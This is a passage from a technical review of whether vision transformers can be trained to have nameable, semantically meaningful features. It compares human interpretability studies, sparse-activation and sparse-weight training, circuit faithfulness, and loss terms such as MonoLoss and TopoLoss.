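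The naming task has two scores. *Plausibility* is the CLIP similarity between a description and the parts of the nine photographs where the feature is most active, with a baseline of 0.19 for mismatched pairs. *Agreement* is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

| Model | Localisability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
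| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Supervised ViT-B beat all four newer models on pointing and on both naming scores. DINOv2 came last on pointing and agreement, yet people were most confident about its features. People evidently feel they understand some features that they can't locate or describe consistently.

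The size of the lead is less certain than the table suggests. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, ViT-B scored 73.8, DINOv3 72.4 and CLIP 72.2. ViT-B's lead over the next-best newer model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP still scored lowest. The features were also chosen by how much they matter for classifying ImageNet images, which may favour supervised models. DINOv2 might have clearer features for other purposes.

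### Would more local features help?

Colin and colleagues looked for properties that distinguish the more interpretable models. The strongest was *locality*, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. It correlated at 0.91 with localisability and 0.99 with plausibility. On one dataset, agreement with people's coarse similarity judgments, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, also correlated at about 0.85 with all three scores. Agreement on finer distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, did not predict interpretability.

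From this they propose training models to have local features and to match the broad categories people use. The hypothesis is sensible, but there is little evidence for it.

With only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual threshold. Locality's correlation with plausibility is well above that, but coarse similarity's is barely above it on the first dataset, and its correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 on a second dataset are below it. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the two properties may also occur together in these models, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

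The small sample also weakens their conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to task performance. Interpretability didn't correlate significantly with classification, segmentation or grouping patches into objects, but the correlation between segmentation and plausibility was −0.77, so a real trade-off is possible. The data do show that better performance doesn't guarantee clearer features.

DINOv3 is the main example in favour of training for local features, because Colin and colleagues describe its objective as explicitly promoting them. It beat DINOv2 by 8.6 points on pointing but only tied with CLIP, whose loss compares whole images with whole captions. Supervised ViT-B, also trained without a locality term, did better than both.

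The DINOv3 model in the study is also a poor test of Gram anchoring. Siméoni and colleagues trained the smaller versions, including ViT-B, to imitate the 6.7-billion-parameter model, without using Gram anchoring in that step. The small model could have inherited locality from the large one, but the Gram anchoring loss was never applied to the small model directly. DINOv3 also differs from DINOv2 in its training data and position encoding, and either could explain the improvement.

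The comparison is also harder to interpret because the features come from SAEs trained after the models. When Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE on each model, only about half of the CLIP and DINOv3 features had a close match in it, compared with 80% for supervised ViT-B. Among the matched features, DINOv3 scores 79.1 and CLIP 76.4. The tie between DINOv3 and CLIP therefore depends partly on the SAE, and the study provides little evidence about whether pretraining makes a model's own neurons meaningful.

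A direct test would be to train the same ViT twice on the same data, with and without a locality loss, and repeat the pointing task. Replacing the locality loss with training on human similarity judgments would test the other half of the recipe in the same way.

### Good outlines without nameable features

It may seem odd that DINOv2 can segment images so well when people struggle with its features. The explanation is that segmentation uses many features at once, while a participant sees one at a time. Suppose a model has two features with these values:

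| Patch | Feature A | Feature B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Grass | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sky | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Feature A responds to zebras and grass, and feature B responds to zebras and sky. A linear classifier can outline the zebra perfectly by adding the two features and marking every patch with a total above 1.5. But neither feature has an obvious name or shows a person where the zebra ends on its own.

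Real features are messier, but Colin and colleagues similarly suggest that the newer models' features tend to blend an object with the scene around it. That could help with many tasks, since zebras, for example, tend to stand on grass. So good segmentation is evidence that the representation as a whole separates objects, but we can learn little from it about individual features.

### Can individual patches be read directly?

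Some researchers try to interpret a ViT's patch tokens by applying its final classifier to each one, as if it were the CLS token. In a photograph of a zebra, one would expect the patches on the zebra to get the highest "zebra" scores. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this in dozens of models by comparing the average score on the object with the average on the background.

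In a standard supervised ViT-B, the object scored higher in 98.4% of images. In the CLIP model of the same size and patch size, it scored higher in only 2.0%, so the map was nearly always inverted. Training details also mattered, since the figure was 92.2% for the supervised model DeiT-B and 1.4% for the smaller DeiT-S.

A model can produce an inverted map without confusing the zebra with the grass. Suppose a zebra patch stores its evidence as +2 and attention multiplies it by ½ before adding it to the CLS token. Another network could store −2 and multiply by −½. Both add +1 to the CLS token, but reading the patch directly gives opposite answers. Schaffer and colleagues prove a stronger result for a small transformer, showing that different weights can implement the same optimal classifier, with identical outputs, while the patch maps are correct, inverted or uninformative. In their experiments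 on artificial images, changing only the random seed could turn a correct map into an inverted one.

Patch readability also fails to predict how well people can locate a model's features. DINOv2's ViT-B had correct maps in 94.4% of images but the lowest localisability in Colin and colleagues' study, while CLIP's features were much easier to locate despite its inverted maps. The readability of a model's patch maps is therefore poor evidence about whether it has semantic structure.

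### Does scale help?

In the main early study of whether larger models have clearer features, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the forced-choice task on 80 units from each of nine models. They concluded that more capable models are not necessarily more interpretable, so designers may not be able to rely on scale alone. The control experiment by Colin and colleagues casts doubt on the exact ranking of those models, but it gives no reason to think that scale helps.

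Object structure doesn't improve steadily with model size either. In Li and colleagues' tests, the probe's accuracy rose from 86.7% for the small DINOv2 to 90.2% for the large one, then fell to 88.8% for the giant one. DINOv3's patch tokens deteriorated in long training runs with large models.

However, an average can hide opposite trends among neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues separated neurons that recur in different models from those that don't (*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, 2026). They ran two models on the same images and matched a neuron in one with a neuron in the other if each correlated most strongly with the other. In vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons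 would have about four times as many matched ones, so their share would fall by about 60%.

The matched neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the other neurons became less selective. To measure selectivity, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron in a series of CLIP-style models and asked it whether the images shared a single visual feature.

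Their explanation builds on superposition. A network with N neurons has a limited budget for keeping features separate, and it spends the budget where it lowers the loss most:

maximise Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

wᵣ is the importance of feature r, sᵣ measures how cleanly a single neuron represents it, and κ is a constant. Each further increase in sᵣ adds less to the logarithm. Raising sᵣ from 0 to 1 adds 0.69, but raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.10. The network therefore represents important features cleanly first. A larger network can represent more features cleanly and improve the first ones further, but many less important features remain mixed.

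This fits the observed pattern, but it assumes that a network always represents more features than it has neurons, so it doesn't settle whether a large enough ViT would separate them all. Dravid and colleagues describe their measures of selectivity as proxies, and the one for vision ignores a neuron's weaker responses. If the trend is real, larger models have more neurons that a person could name, but also a growing majority that mix concepts, which anyone explaining a whole decision would have to account for.

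## Does training with sparsity do what pruning does not?

Training with sparsity can probably do what pruning does not, but nobody seems to have tested this directly in a ViT. The question is also harder to answer because "sparsity" can refer to activations or weights. With sparse activations, only a few features respond to any one image. Pruning instead makes weights sparse, which means most of the connections between units are missing. The best results for vision models involve sparse activations, while the best results for sparse weights come from language models.

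### How a ReLU can separate features

Contrastive training, the kind CLIP uses, compares inputs only through the similarity of their vectors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* that rotating all the vectors together therefore doesn't change the loss. If a zebra has the vector (1, 0) and a piano (0, 1), for example, rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so the zebra now activates both features instead of one.

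They fix this by putting a ReLU at the end of the encoder, which rules out the rotated version because it contains a negative number. The ReLU also encourages sparsity without a penalty term. If no vector contains negative numbers, the similarity of two images is a sum of products that can't cancel out, so it is zero only if the images have no active features in common. Training pushes unrelated images towards low similarity, and therefore towards using different features.

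With the ReLU, contrastive learning becomes a form of *non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF), an older method that explains a table of non-negative numbers as a sum of parts. Applied to photographs of faces, NMF finds recognisable parts of the face. In contrastive learning, the table Ā records how often training pairs any two views of images, adjusted for how common each view is. For one common version of the loss, training is equivalent to minimising

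‖Ā − FFᵀ‖²

where each row of F is the model's vector for one view, scaled by how common the view is. Requiring every entry of F to be zero or more turns this into NMF. The full table would be impossibly large, since it covers every possible crop of every image, but contrastive training needs only samples from it.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the best solution is unique, apart from the order and scale of the features. The proof assumes that images belong to hidden classes, that the two views in a pair are independent draws from the same class, and that every class has at least one image that belongs to no other class. Each feature then measures how likely an image is to belong to one hidden class. Uniqueness solves the rotation problem, but the hidden classes are whatever groups the training pairs link, and people may have no names for them.

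With SimCLR, a self-supervised contrastive method, about 90% of the features were zero for a typical image. A linear classifier on the features scored 69.4% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 68.7% without the ReLU. To measure separation, Wang and colleagues estimated how much information each feature carries that the others don't. The average score for the top ten features rose from 0.79 to 5.93, but the average for all features hardly changed (0.47 to 0.48), so the benefit is concentrated in a small share of the features.

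### Sparse CLIP

Qin and colleagues at Meta used the same idea to train a large CLIP model. Sparse CLIP processes an image-caption pair as follows:

1. A ViT-L/14, a large ViT with 14-pixel patches, processes the image as usual.
2. The final projection, a linear layer that would normally output 768 numbers, outputs 72 times as many, or 55,296.
3. A ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero.
4. The text encoder turns the caption into a vector of the same kind.
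5. The ordinary contrastive loss makes matching pairs similar and mismatched pairs dissimilar.

The result resembles an SAE without its decoder, except that the features have to match images with captions instead of rebuilding activations.

In small-scale tests with 15 million pairs, the model needed both changes. Adding the ReLU without widening the projection lowered accuracy, and widening the projection without adding the ReLU brought no improvement and left every feature active.

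Qin and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty on the activations and TopK, which kept only the 512 largest activations. Both methods are common in SAEs, but here they gave clearly lower accuracy than the ReLU. This is probably because they sharply reduced the number of active features from the start of training, before the model had learned which features were useful. With the ReLU, sparsity developed gradually. L1 or TopK might do better if they were tightened gradually, so the test doesn't rule them out.

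CLIP multiplies similarities by a learned number, the *logit scale*, before computing the loss, and a lower cap on this number makes the features sparser. Qin and colleagues have no full explanation for this. One possibility is that a low cap forces the model to widen the similarity gap between right and wrong captions. At a scale of 50, a gap of 0.10 makes the right caption about 150 (e⁵) times as likely as a wrong one. At 40, the same odds need a gap of 0.125. Since similarities can't go below zero, one way to widen the gap is for unrelated inputs to share fewer features.

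The two full-scale models, called Sparse and Sparse+, used caps of 50 and 40. They trained on 2.2 billion pairs for about six passes.

| | Dense CLIP | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Zero-shot accuracy, average of six datasets | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Zero-shot accuracy, ImageNet only | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Finding the right image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
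| Finding the right caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

The Sparse model's higher average in zero-shot classification, meaning classification without training on the task, comes from a single dataset, ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that tend to fool classifiers. It scored 71.9 on that dataset, compared with 67.8 for the dense model. On the other five datasets, it scored about 0.2 points lower than the dense model on average. So sparsity had little effect on classification overall, but it made retrieval worse. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of an image, while the captions in the retrieval test usually mention several.

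### What do the features represent?

Clarity is the average similarity of the images that activate a feature. On ImageNet, the two sparse models scored 0.549 and 0.559, two publicly released SAEs for CLIP scored 0.519 and 0.521, and the dataset's baseline was 0.485. Sparse+ exceeded the baseline by about twice as much as either SAE did.

This is weak evidence that building sparsity in beats adding an SAE afterwards, because the SAEs came from different models. The first SAE reads from a smaller ViT with 32-pixel patches and was trained only on ImageNet. A fair comparison would train an SAE of the same size on Qin and colleagues' dense model. The evaluation also included no test with people, and the encoder that computed the scores was another CLIP model, which may share Sparse CLIP's mistakes.

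The features are also less sparse than they seem from the percentages. An image still activates about 365 of the 55,296 features (0.66%), which is nearly half the number of dimensions in the dense model's embedding. A person could name the strongest few, but a complete description of one image would include hundreds of features.

More distinctively, most of Sparse CLIP's features respond to both images and text. Earlier research found that SAEs trained on CLIP's joint image-text space mostly learn features for one or the other. One reason for the difference is that Sparse CLIP's loss discourages such features. A feature that is active for images but never for captions adds nothing to the match between them, but it makes the image's vector longer and so lowers the cosine similarity. SAE training doesn't discourage these features in the same way, because they can help reconstruct the activations.

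This makes the features easier to name. Qin and colleagues fed 98,619 words through the text encoder and recorded which ones activated each feature most. One feature responded to British currency, buildings and food, and its top words were mostly names of cities. Some features still mix concepts, such as one that responds to both conjunctivitis and eye make-up. Features can also change meaning during training. One began as "goatee", became "Ryan Gosling" and ended as "David Beckham". The loss encourages features to separate, but it doesn't determine which concept each feature represents.

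### Do the features affect anything?

Qin and colleagues connected Sparse+ to a language model and trained the combination to answer questions about images. They then ran a steering test on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they used the text encoder to find the features for the correct label and set them to zero. They also raised the features for another label, chosen at random. For a photograph of a zebra, they might switch off "zebra" and switch on "piano" before asking the model to name the main subject.

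The answers shifted from the correct label towards the new one. Changing one or two features worked best, because larger interventions increasingly produced abnormally long, corrupted answers. The test shows that the features affect the language model's output and that text alone is enough to find the right ones. It doesn't show that these features work better than SAE features, since Qin and colleagues didn't run the same test on an SAE.

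The main limitation is that only the final embedding is sparse. The layers beneath it are the same as in an ordinary ViT, so the features can show that the embedding contains "zebra" but not how the network recognised one. The units in those layers may be as polysemantic as before.

The wider projection also adds 14% to the parameters of the vision tower, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether the extra parameters explain some of the performance. The small-scale test of widening without a ReLU can't answer this question, because a linear layer that expands 768 numbers to 55,296 only rearranges the information in those 768 numbers, so its extra parameters can add little. A better control would be a dense model with an extra nonlinear layer of the same size.

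Sparse activations can also help inside a network, at least in language models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that uses TopK in its MLPs. Another language model described each neuron based on the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict which new examples activated the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, which is reported as 43% higher than for a dense model with the same loss. This implies about 61% for the dense model, compared with 50% for guessing. TopK can evidently work during training, despite its poor results in Sparse CLIP.

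### Sparse weights in language models

Sparse weights might make a network's computation, as well as its features, easier to follow. With this aim, Gao and colleagues trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually kept fewer weights, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

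The method essentially prunes the network at every training step, but the network can adapt while it is still learning. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if later updates make it large enough. The limit on nonzero weights is also much stricter than in Zhang's 70% model, which left each hidden MLP unit with 230 inputs. In the sparsest language models, a neuron can read from only a few channels, so it can't easily use a concept spread over hundreds.

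To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each task. At the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Both neurons have clear meanings on this task, but Gao and colleagues found that only some nodes in their circuits keep a single meaning across all the training text. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes.

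Sparse weights may not be the only cause of the improvement, because the models also had a mild limit on activations, with one in four nonzero. The 16-fold figure comes from a comparison with a dense model, so it doesn't show how a dense model pruned to the same sparsity would have done.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Wider models offer a better trade-off between ability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists both problems as unsolved. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce frontier models. They hope to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, and learn from it how such systems work.

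### Are the small circuits faithful?

A small circuit is useful only if the full model works the same way. A replication using sparse models trained on simple stories gives reason to doubt that it does. The replication confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense models, but found several problems with those circuits.

One test used a nonsense task. Given the start of a sentence about a boy or a girl, the circuit had to continue with "is" for a boy's name and "when" for a girl's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible task of choosing between "he" and "she" took about 10 nodes. So the search can build a rule that the full model doesn't follow, as Zhang's search did when it learned from the labels.

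Circuits for sensible tasks could be misleading too. In one circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, but in the full model it focused on the name. Some nodes also meant different things in the circuit and in the full model. When the search used only sentences with one male and one female name, many circuits used a shortcut that failed when both names had the same gender. The full model usually completed those sentences correctly.

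These results don't show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong. The replication set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may be more faithful. The replication's conclusion also applies only to the search method, so it leaves open whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. Zhang later changed the search for ViT circuits to address two of the known faults (rules that the model doesn't use and amplification by LayerNorm). The change didn't address the tendency of circuits to generalise differently from the model.

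Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that averaging out nodes is an imperfect test of faithfulness, but they also had other evidence. Removing only the circuit's few nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task. They also used one circuit to predict a mistake. That circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal, and the full model did fail on long lists. This successful prediction is better evidence than the circuit's size, because a circuit that only matched the model on the original examples would have been unlikely to reveal a new mistake.

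### Testing one weight at a time

Another way around the problem is to study individual weights instead of circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description can capture when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe those places. Then they scored the description on new text.

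Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Keeping the weight only where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.001 above its original value, so the rule recovers 90% of the effect. Keeping it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves the loss 0.008 above that value, which recovers 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the rule covers no more than half of the text. The second condition excludes rules that succeed by applying almost everywhere.

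| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably pass |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The share of interpretable weights was about six times as large in the sparse one, and this result doesn't depend on the disputed circuit search. However, even in the sparse models, about 85% or more of the nonzero weights failed the interpretability test, and a rule that passes the test describes when a weight matters but not what it does.

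### Adding sparsity to a trained model

The results so far might suggest that sparsity has to be present from early in training. Work on language models complicates this. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave each attention connection between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed, and fine-tuned trained models to

minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ

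where τ is close to the original model's loss. The pressure towards sparsity grows as long as the loss stays below τ and eases off when it rises above. In OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, only 0.44% of the connections stayed open, while the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in the fine-tuned models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges.

Fine-tuning can therefore reorganise a trained model substantially if the objective rewards it. So the timing of Zhang's pruning may not fully explain why it failed, since the fine-tuning afterwards rewarded only correct predictions. But Draye and colleagues simplified the routes between tokens. In a ViT, that could make it easier to see which patches influence each other, but not to name the features they exchange.

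Sparse weights don't necessarily require retraining either. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix W of a trained language model as a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

This method inserts intermediate units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. For example, if 100 inputs all connect to the same 100 outputs with equal weights, the original matrix needs 10,000 connections, but a single intermediate unit needs only 200. Pruning could only delete some of the 10,000. At equal fidelity to the original model, the method produced circuits with fewer connections than other post-hoc methods did. Sparse weights may be more useful when a method can also add new units to organise them.

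A third approach applies sparsity during training and then removes it. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) added gates that let only the k most relevant units in each group through. The model, which had about 3.6 million parameters, learned to predict text both with and without the gates, and ran without them afterwards. Its circuits were smaller and its neurons easier to describe than those of a standard model. They also report that it was less sparse overall, but they measured this by the total size of the activations, which can rise when active neurons respond more strongly, even if no more of them are active.

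### Would sparse weights help a vision transformer?

Researchers have trained ViTs with sparse weights from scratch, as Zhang notes, but apparently nobody has measured how semantically meaningful their units are. The closest evidence, from CNNs, is discouraging.

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Sparse Networks from Scratch*, trained CNNs that stayed sparse throughout training. After each pass through the data, they removed the smallest weights and added new ones where the training signal suggested these would reduce the error most. They then measured how much of each channel's activation came from whichever of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 activated it most. In all three networks, channels were less specialised after sparse training than after dense training, although the evidence was weaker for one of them. They concluded that sparse networks may learn more general features. More general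 features are not necessarily harder to name, since a channel that detects stripes would also score low on this measure. However, Frankle and Bau did count textures and parts, and their retrained sparse CNNs gained no interpretable units.

Neither experiment closely matches Gao and colleagues' method. The CNNs kept far more of their weights, up to half in one case, and had no limit on their activations. They also kept their original width, whereas Gao and colleagues widened their models while holding the number of nonzero weights constant. Width may matter most, because a network that stops mixing concepts needs more units to represent them. In Sparse CLIP, too, the ReLU lowered accuracy until Qin and colleagues widened the layer. A ViT that lost most of its connections but gained no units might therefore be no easier to interpret than those CNNs.

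## Can a loss term ask for semantic structure directly?

Adding a loss term can give a ViT some semantic structure, most clearly an arrangement of images by human categories. There is little evidence so far that adding one makes the ViT's own units easier to name. Researchers have tried loss terms that reward units that respond to similar images, neighbouring units with similar weights, modules with few connections between them, and image similarities that match human judgments.

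### Turning MonoScore into a loss

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues made MonoScore, which rates how similar a unit's activating images are, part of training with a term called *MonoLoss*:

L_mono = 1 − average MonoScore of the active units

total loss = base loss + λ · L_mono

The main obstacle was computation. The original procedure compares every pair of images, and 65,536 images form about 2.1 billion pairs. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues replaced the comparisons with three running sums for each unit. If aₙ is the unit's rescaled activation on image n, and hₙ is the image's vector from a frozen encoder, scaled to length 1, then

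u = Σ aₙ

v = Σ aₙ²

w = Σ aₙhₙ

MonoScore = (‖w‖² − v) / (u² − v)

This works because squaring a sum multiplies every item by every other item, which covers all the pairs at once. It also multiplies each item by itself, and subtracting v removes those extra terms. In the earlier example with two zebras and a piano, the activations were 1, 0.8 and 0.5, so u = 2.3 and v = 1.89. With ‖w‖² = 3.69, the score is (3.69 − 1.89)/(2.3² − 1.89) = 1.80/3.40, or about 0.53, as before.

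On one GPU, the time to compute the score for 65,536 images fell from 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds. During SAE training, the method computes the score on one batch of images at a time, which made each pass about 4% slower.

### Cleaner autoencoders

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used MonoLoss in two ways. In most experiments, they added it when training SAEs on features from a frozen vision model. The table shows ImageNet results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch. Purity is the share of a unit's activating images that belong to its most common class.

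| Source of the features | MonoScore | Binary purity | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.437 → 0.602 | 0.144 → 0.462 | 84.6% → 84.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.466 → 0.583 | 0.233 → 0.326 | 84.6% → 84.8% |
| Supervised ViT-L | 0.245 → 0.646 | 0.152 → 0.723 | 78.7% → 76.3% |

Purity rose in all 12 combinations of encoder and SAE type, and the supervised ViT's features gained the most. The SAEs usually reproduced slightly less of the original activations. Too much weight on MonoLoss can also make units useless. At the strongest setting, nearly 40% of the units in the SigLIP 2 SAE fell to a score of zero.

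MonoLoss gave good results for SAEs, which are a post-hoc tool, but the underlying vision models did not change. These experiments therefore don't show that a ViT can have clear units by design.

### Finetuning CLIP

The second use comes closer to that goal. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues finetuned CLIP ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50, a CNN, to classify images. When they applied MonoLoss directly to the pretrained model, the model overfitted to a fixed set of images, which kept the score high. They suspect this happened because ordinary training hadn't prepared the last layer to be monosemantic, so they inserted a new linear layer before the classifier and applied MonoLoss to that layer's outputs.

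| Accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 | No MonoLoss | Best of four values of λ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.45% | 78.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.09% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.04% | 88.47% |

The gains amount to about 35 more correct answers out of 50,000 on ImageNet, 11 out of 10,000 on CIFAR-10 and 43 out of 10,000 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, three of the four values of λ gave slightly lower accuracy than training without MonoLoss. ResNet-50 gained 0.6 points on ImageNet at one value of λ and nothing at the other three. These results don't firmly show that MonoLoss improves accuracy, so the safest conclusion is only that it reduces accuracy very little, if at all.

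The evidence about the units themselves consists of example images. In one comparison, a unit trained without MonoLoss responded to 5,170 images, including dogs, airplanes and horses, while the unit with the same rank in the MonoLoss model responded to 206 images, mostly of frogs. Their MonoScores were much closer, at 0.806 and 0.881, so a unit that mixes dogs with airplanes can still score above 0.8. The scores use image similarities from a frozen CLIP ViT-B/32, which tends to rate even unrelated images as fairly similar. In the CLIP experiments, the units were therefore scored with the original version of the model being finetuned.

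We learn little from this about the backbone's own units, because both the loss and the examples concern the inserted layer. A unit there that responds only to frogs can add up signals from many mixed units below it, much as a classifier does when it computes a frog score. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues measured purity only for the SAEs, so the claim that MonoLoss makes a vision model itself more monosemantic rests on selected pictures from one added layer.

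### Does a higher score mean a clearer unit?

Because training maximised MonoScore, a higher score is not enough to show that a unit has become clearer. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports a user study in which people mostly agreed with MonoScore's ranking, but the units in that study were not trained to score well. Training on the score can also raise it in ways that people wouldn't count as an improvement. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable when it becomes a target.

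Class purity is a partly independent check because it uses human labels that don't appear in MonoLoss, so a unit can't raise its purity just by exploiting the encoder's mistakes. The rise from 0.152 to 0.723 is therefore evidence that the SAE's units became more selective. A large rise is more informative because purity can stay low even when MonoScore improves. With plain ReLU SAEs on CLIP, MonoScore rose from 0.456 to 0.550, but purity rose only from 0.002 to 0.007.

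However, units that are too narrow score highly on both measures. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, one ResNet-50 unit trained with MonoLoss responded to only 73 images, all of horses. The test set contains 1,000 horse images, so the unit missed more than 90% of them. Its purity is perfect, but its AUROC for horses would be only about 0.54, barely above chance.

MonoScore and purity also tend to be higher for units that represent categories than for units that represent attributes. Suppose a stripes unit responds equally to 50 photographs of zebras and 50 of striped shirts. If the similarity between photographs is 0.8 within each group and 0.3 across the groups, the unit's MonoScore is about 0.55. If the unit stopped responding to shirts, its MonoScore would rise to 0.8 and its purity from 0.5 to 1, even though the model would have replaced a good stripes unit with a zebra unit.

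Neither measure penalises duplicates. The published examples from the MonoLoss SAEs include two units for cats and two for jellyfish. Ordinary SAEs also learn near-copies, so this isn't necessarily a problem, but a count of distinct concepts would show whether MonoLoss makes duplication worse.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues acknowledge that the loss depends on the quality of the encoder, and suggest combining several encoders, which would make it harder for training to exploit any one encoder's errors. This wouldn't solve the problem of narrow units, because every encoder would still represent 73 horses as similar. Tests with people, such as Colin and colleagues' pointing task, would be more convincing because they don't use the trained score.

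### Giving neurons a place on a map

Neighbouring neurons in the brain often do similar things, but the neurons in a layer of a ViT have no meaningful positions. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) points out that ordinary losses stay the same when the neurons in a layer swap places, so training does not favour putting related neurons next to each other. Its method creates this preference by giving neurons positions and penalising long-distance connections.

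Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) use a simpler term, *TopoLoss*, in *TopoNets*. They arrange a layer's output units on a two-dimensional sheet, with each unit represented by its incoming weights, then blur the sheet and train the model to keep the original similar to the blurred copy. Blurring averages neighbours, so the two match best when nearby units have similar weights. Deb and colleagues applied TopoLoss to CNNs, language models and a ViT, and reproduced some of the spatial patterns of the brain's visual and language areas. They aimed to make models more like the brain while losing less accuracy than earlier methods, not to make single units easier to name.

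Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested whether a similar loss helps interpretability. Their version penalises differences between neighbours directly:

L_topo = α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over pairs of adjacent units i and j, and wᵢ is the weight vector of unit i. For example, neighbours with weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.1) add 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 to the sum.

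A model can lower this penalty without organising anything. Ranka and colleagues applied it to the last linear step of each attention block. Halving all the weights in that step and doubling its inputs would leave the network's output unchanged but cut the penalty to a quarter. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, limits this rescaling but doesn't prevent it. The original TopoLoss avoids the problem because it uses cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on the size of the weights.

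Ranka and colleagues trained a small ViT, ViT-S/16, on 100 ImageNet classes, with three random seeds for each of three values of α.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Effect of a class's top 16 units, relative to random units | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.79 |
| Average distance between those 16 units | 10.60 | 10.53 | 9.95 |
| Monosemanticity of neurons | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |

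For the second row, they found the 16 units that a class activated most and copied their activations from an image of that class into an image of another class. They then divided the resulting change in the model's output by the change from copying 16 random units. With strong TopoLoss, the top units had 2.79 times the effect of random ones, compared with 1.68 times in the ordinary model.

Ranka and colleagues call the 16 units a "topographic cluster", but they chose them by activation rather than position. Even with strong TopoLoss, the units were only 6% closer together than in the ordinary model. Random units would be 10.62 apart on average. At α = 0.1, the units' spacing had hardly changed, but the causal ratio had already risen by about half of its total increase. Concentrating the effect therefore doesn't seem to require the units to be close together.

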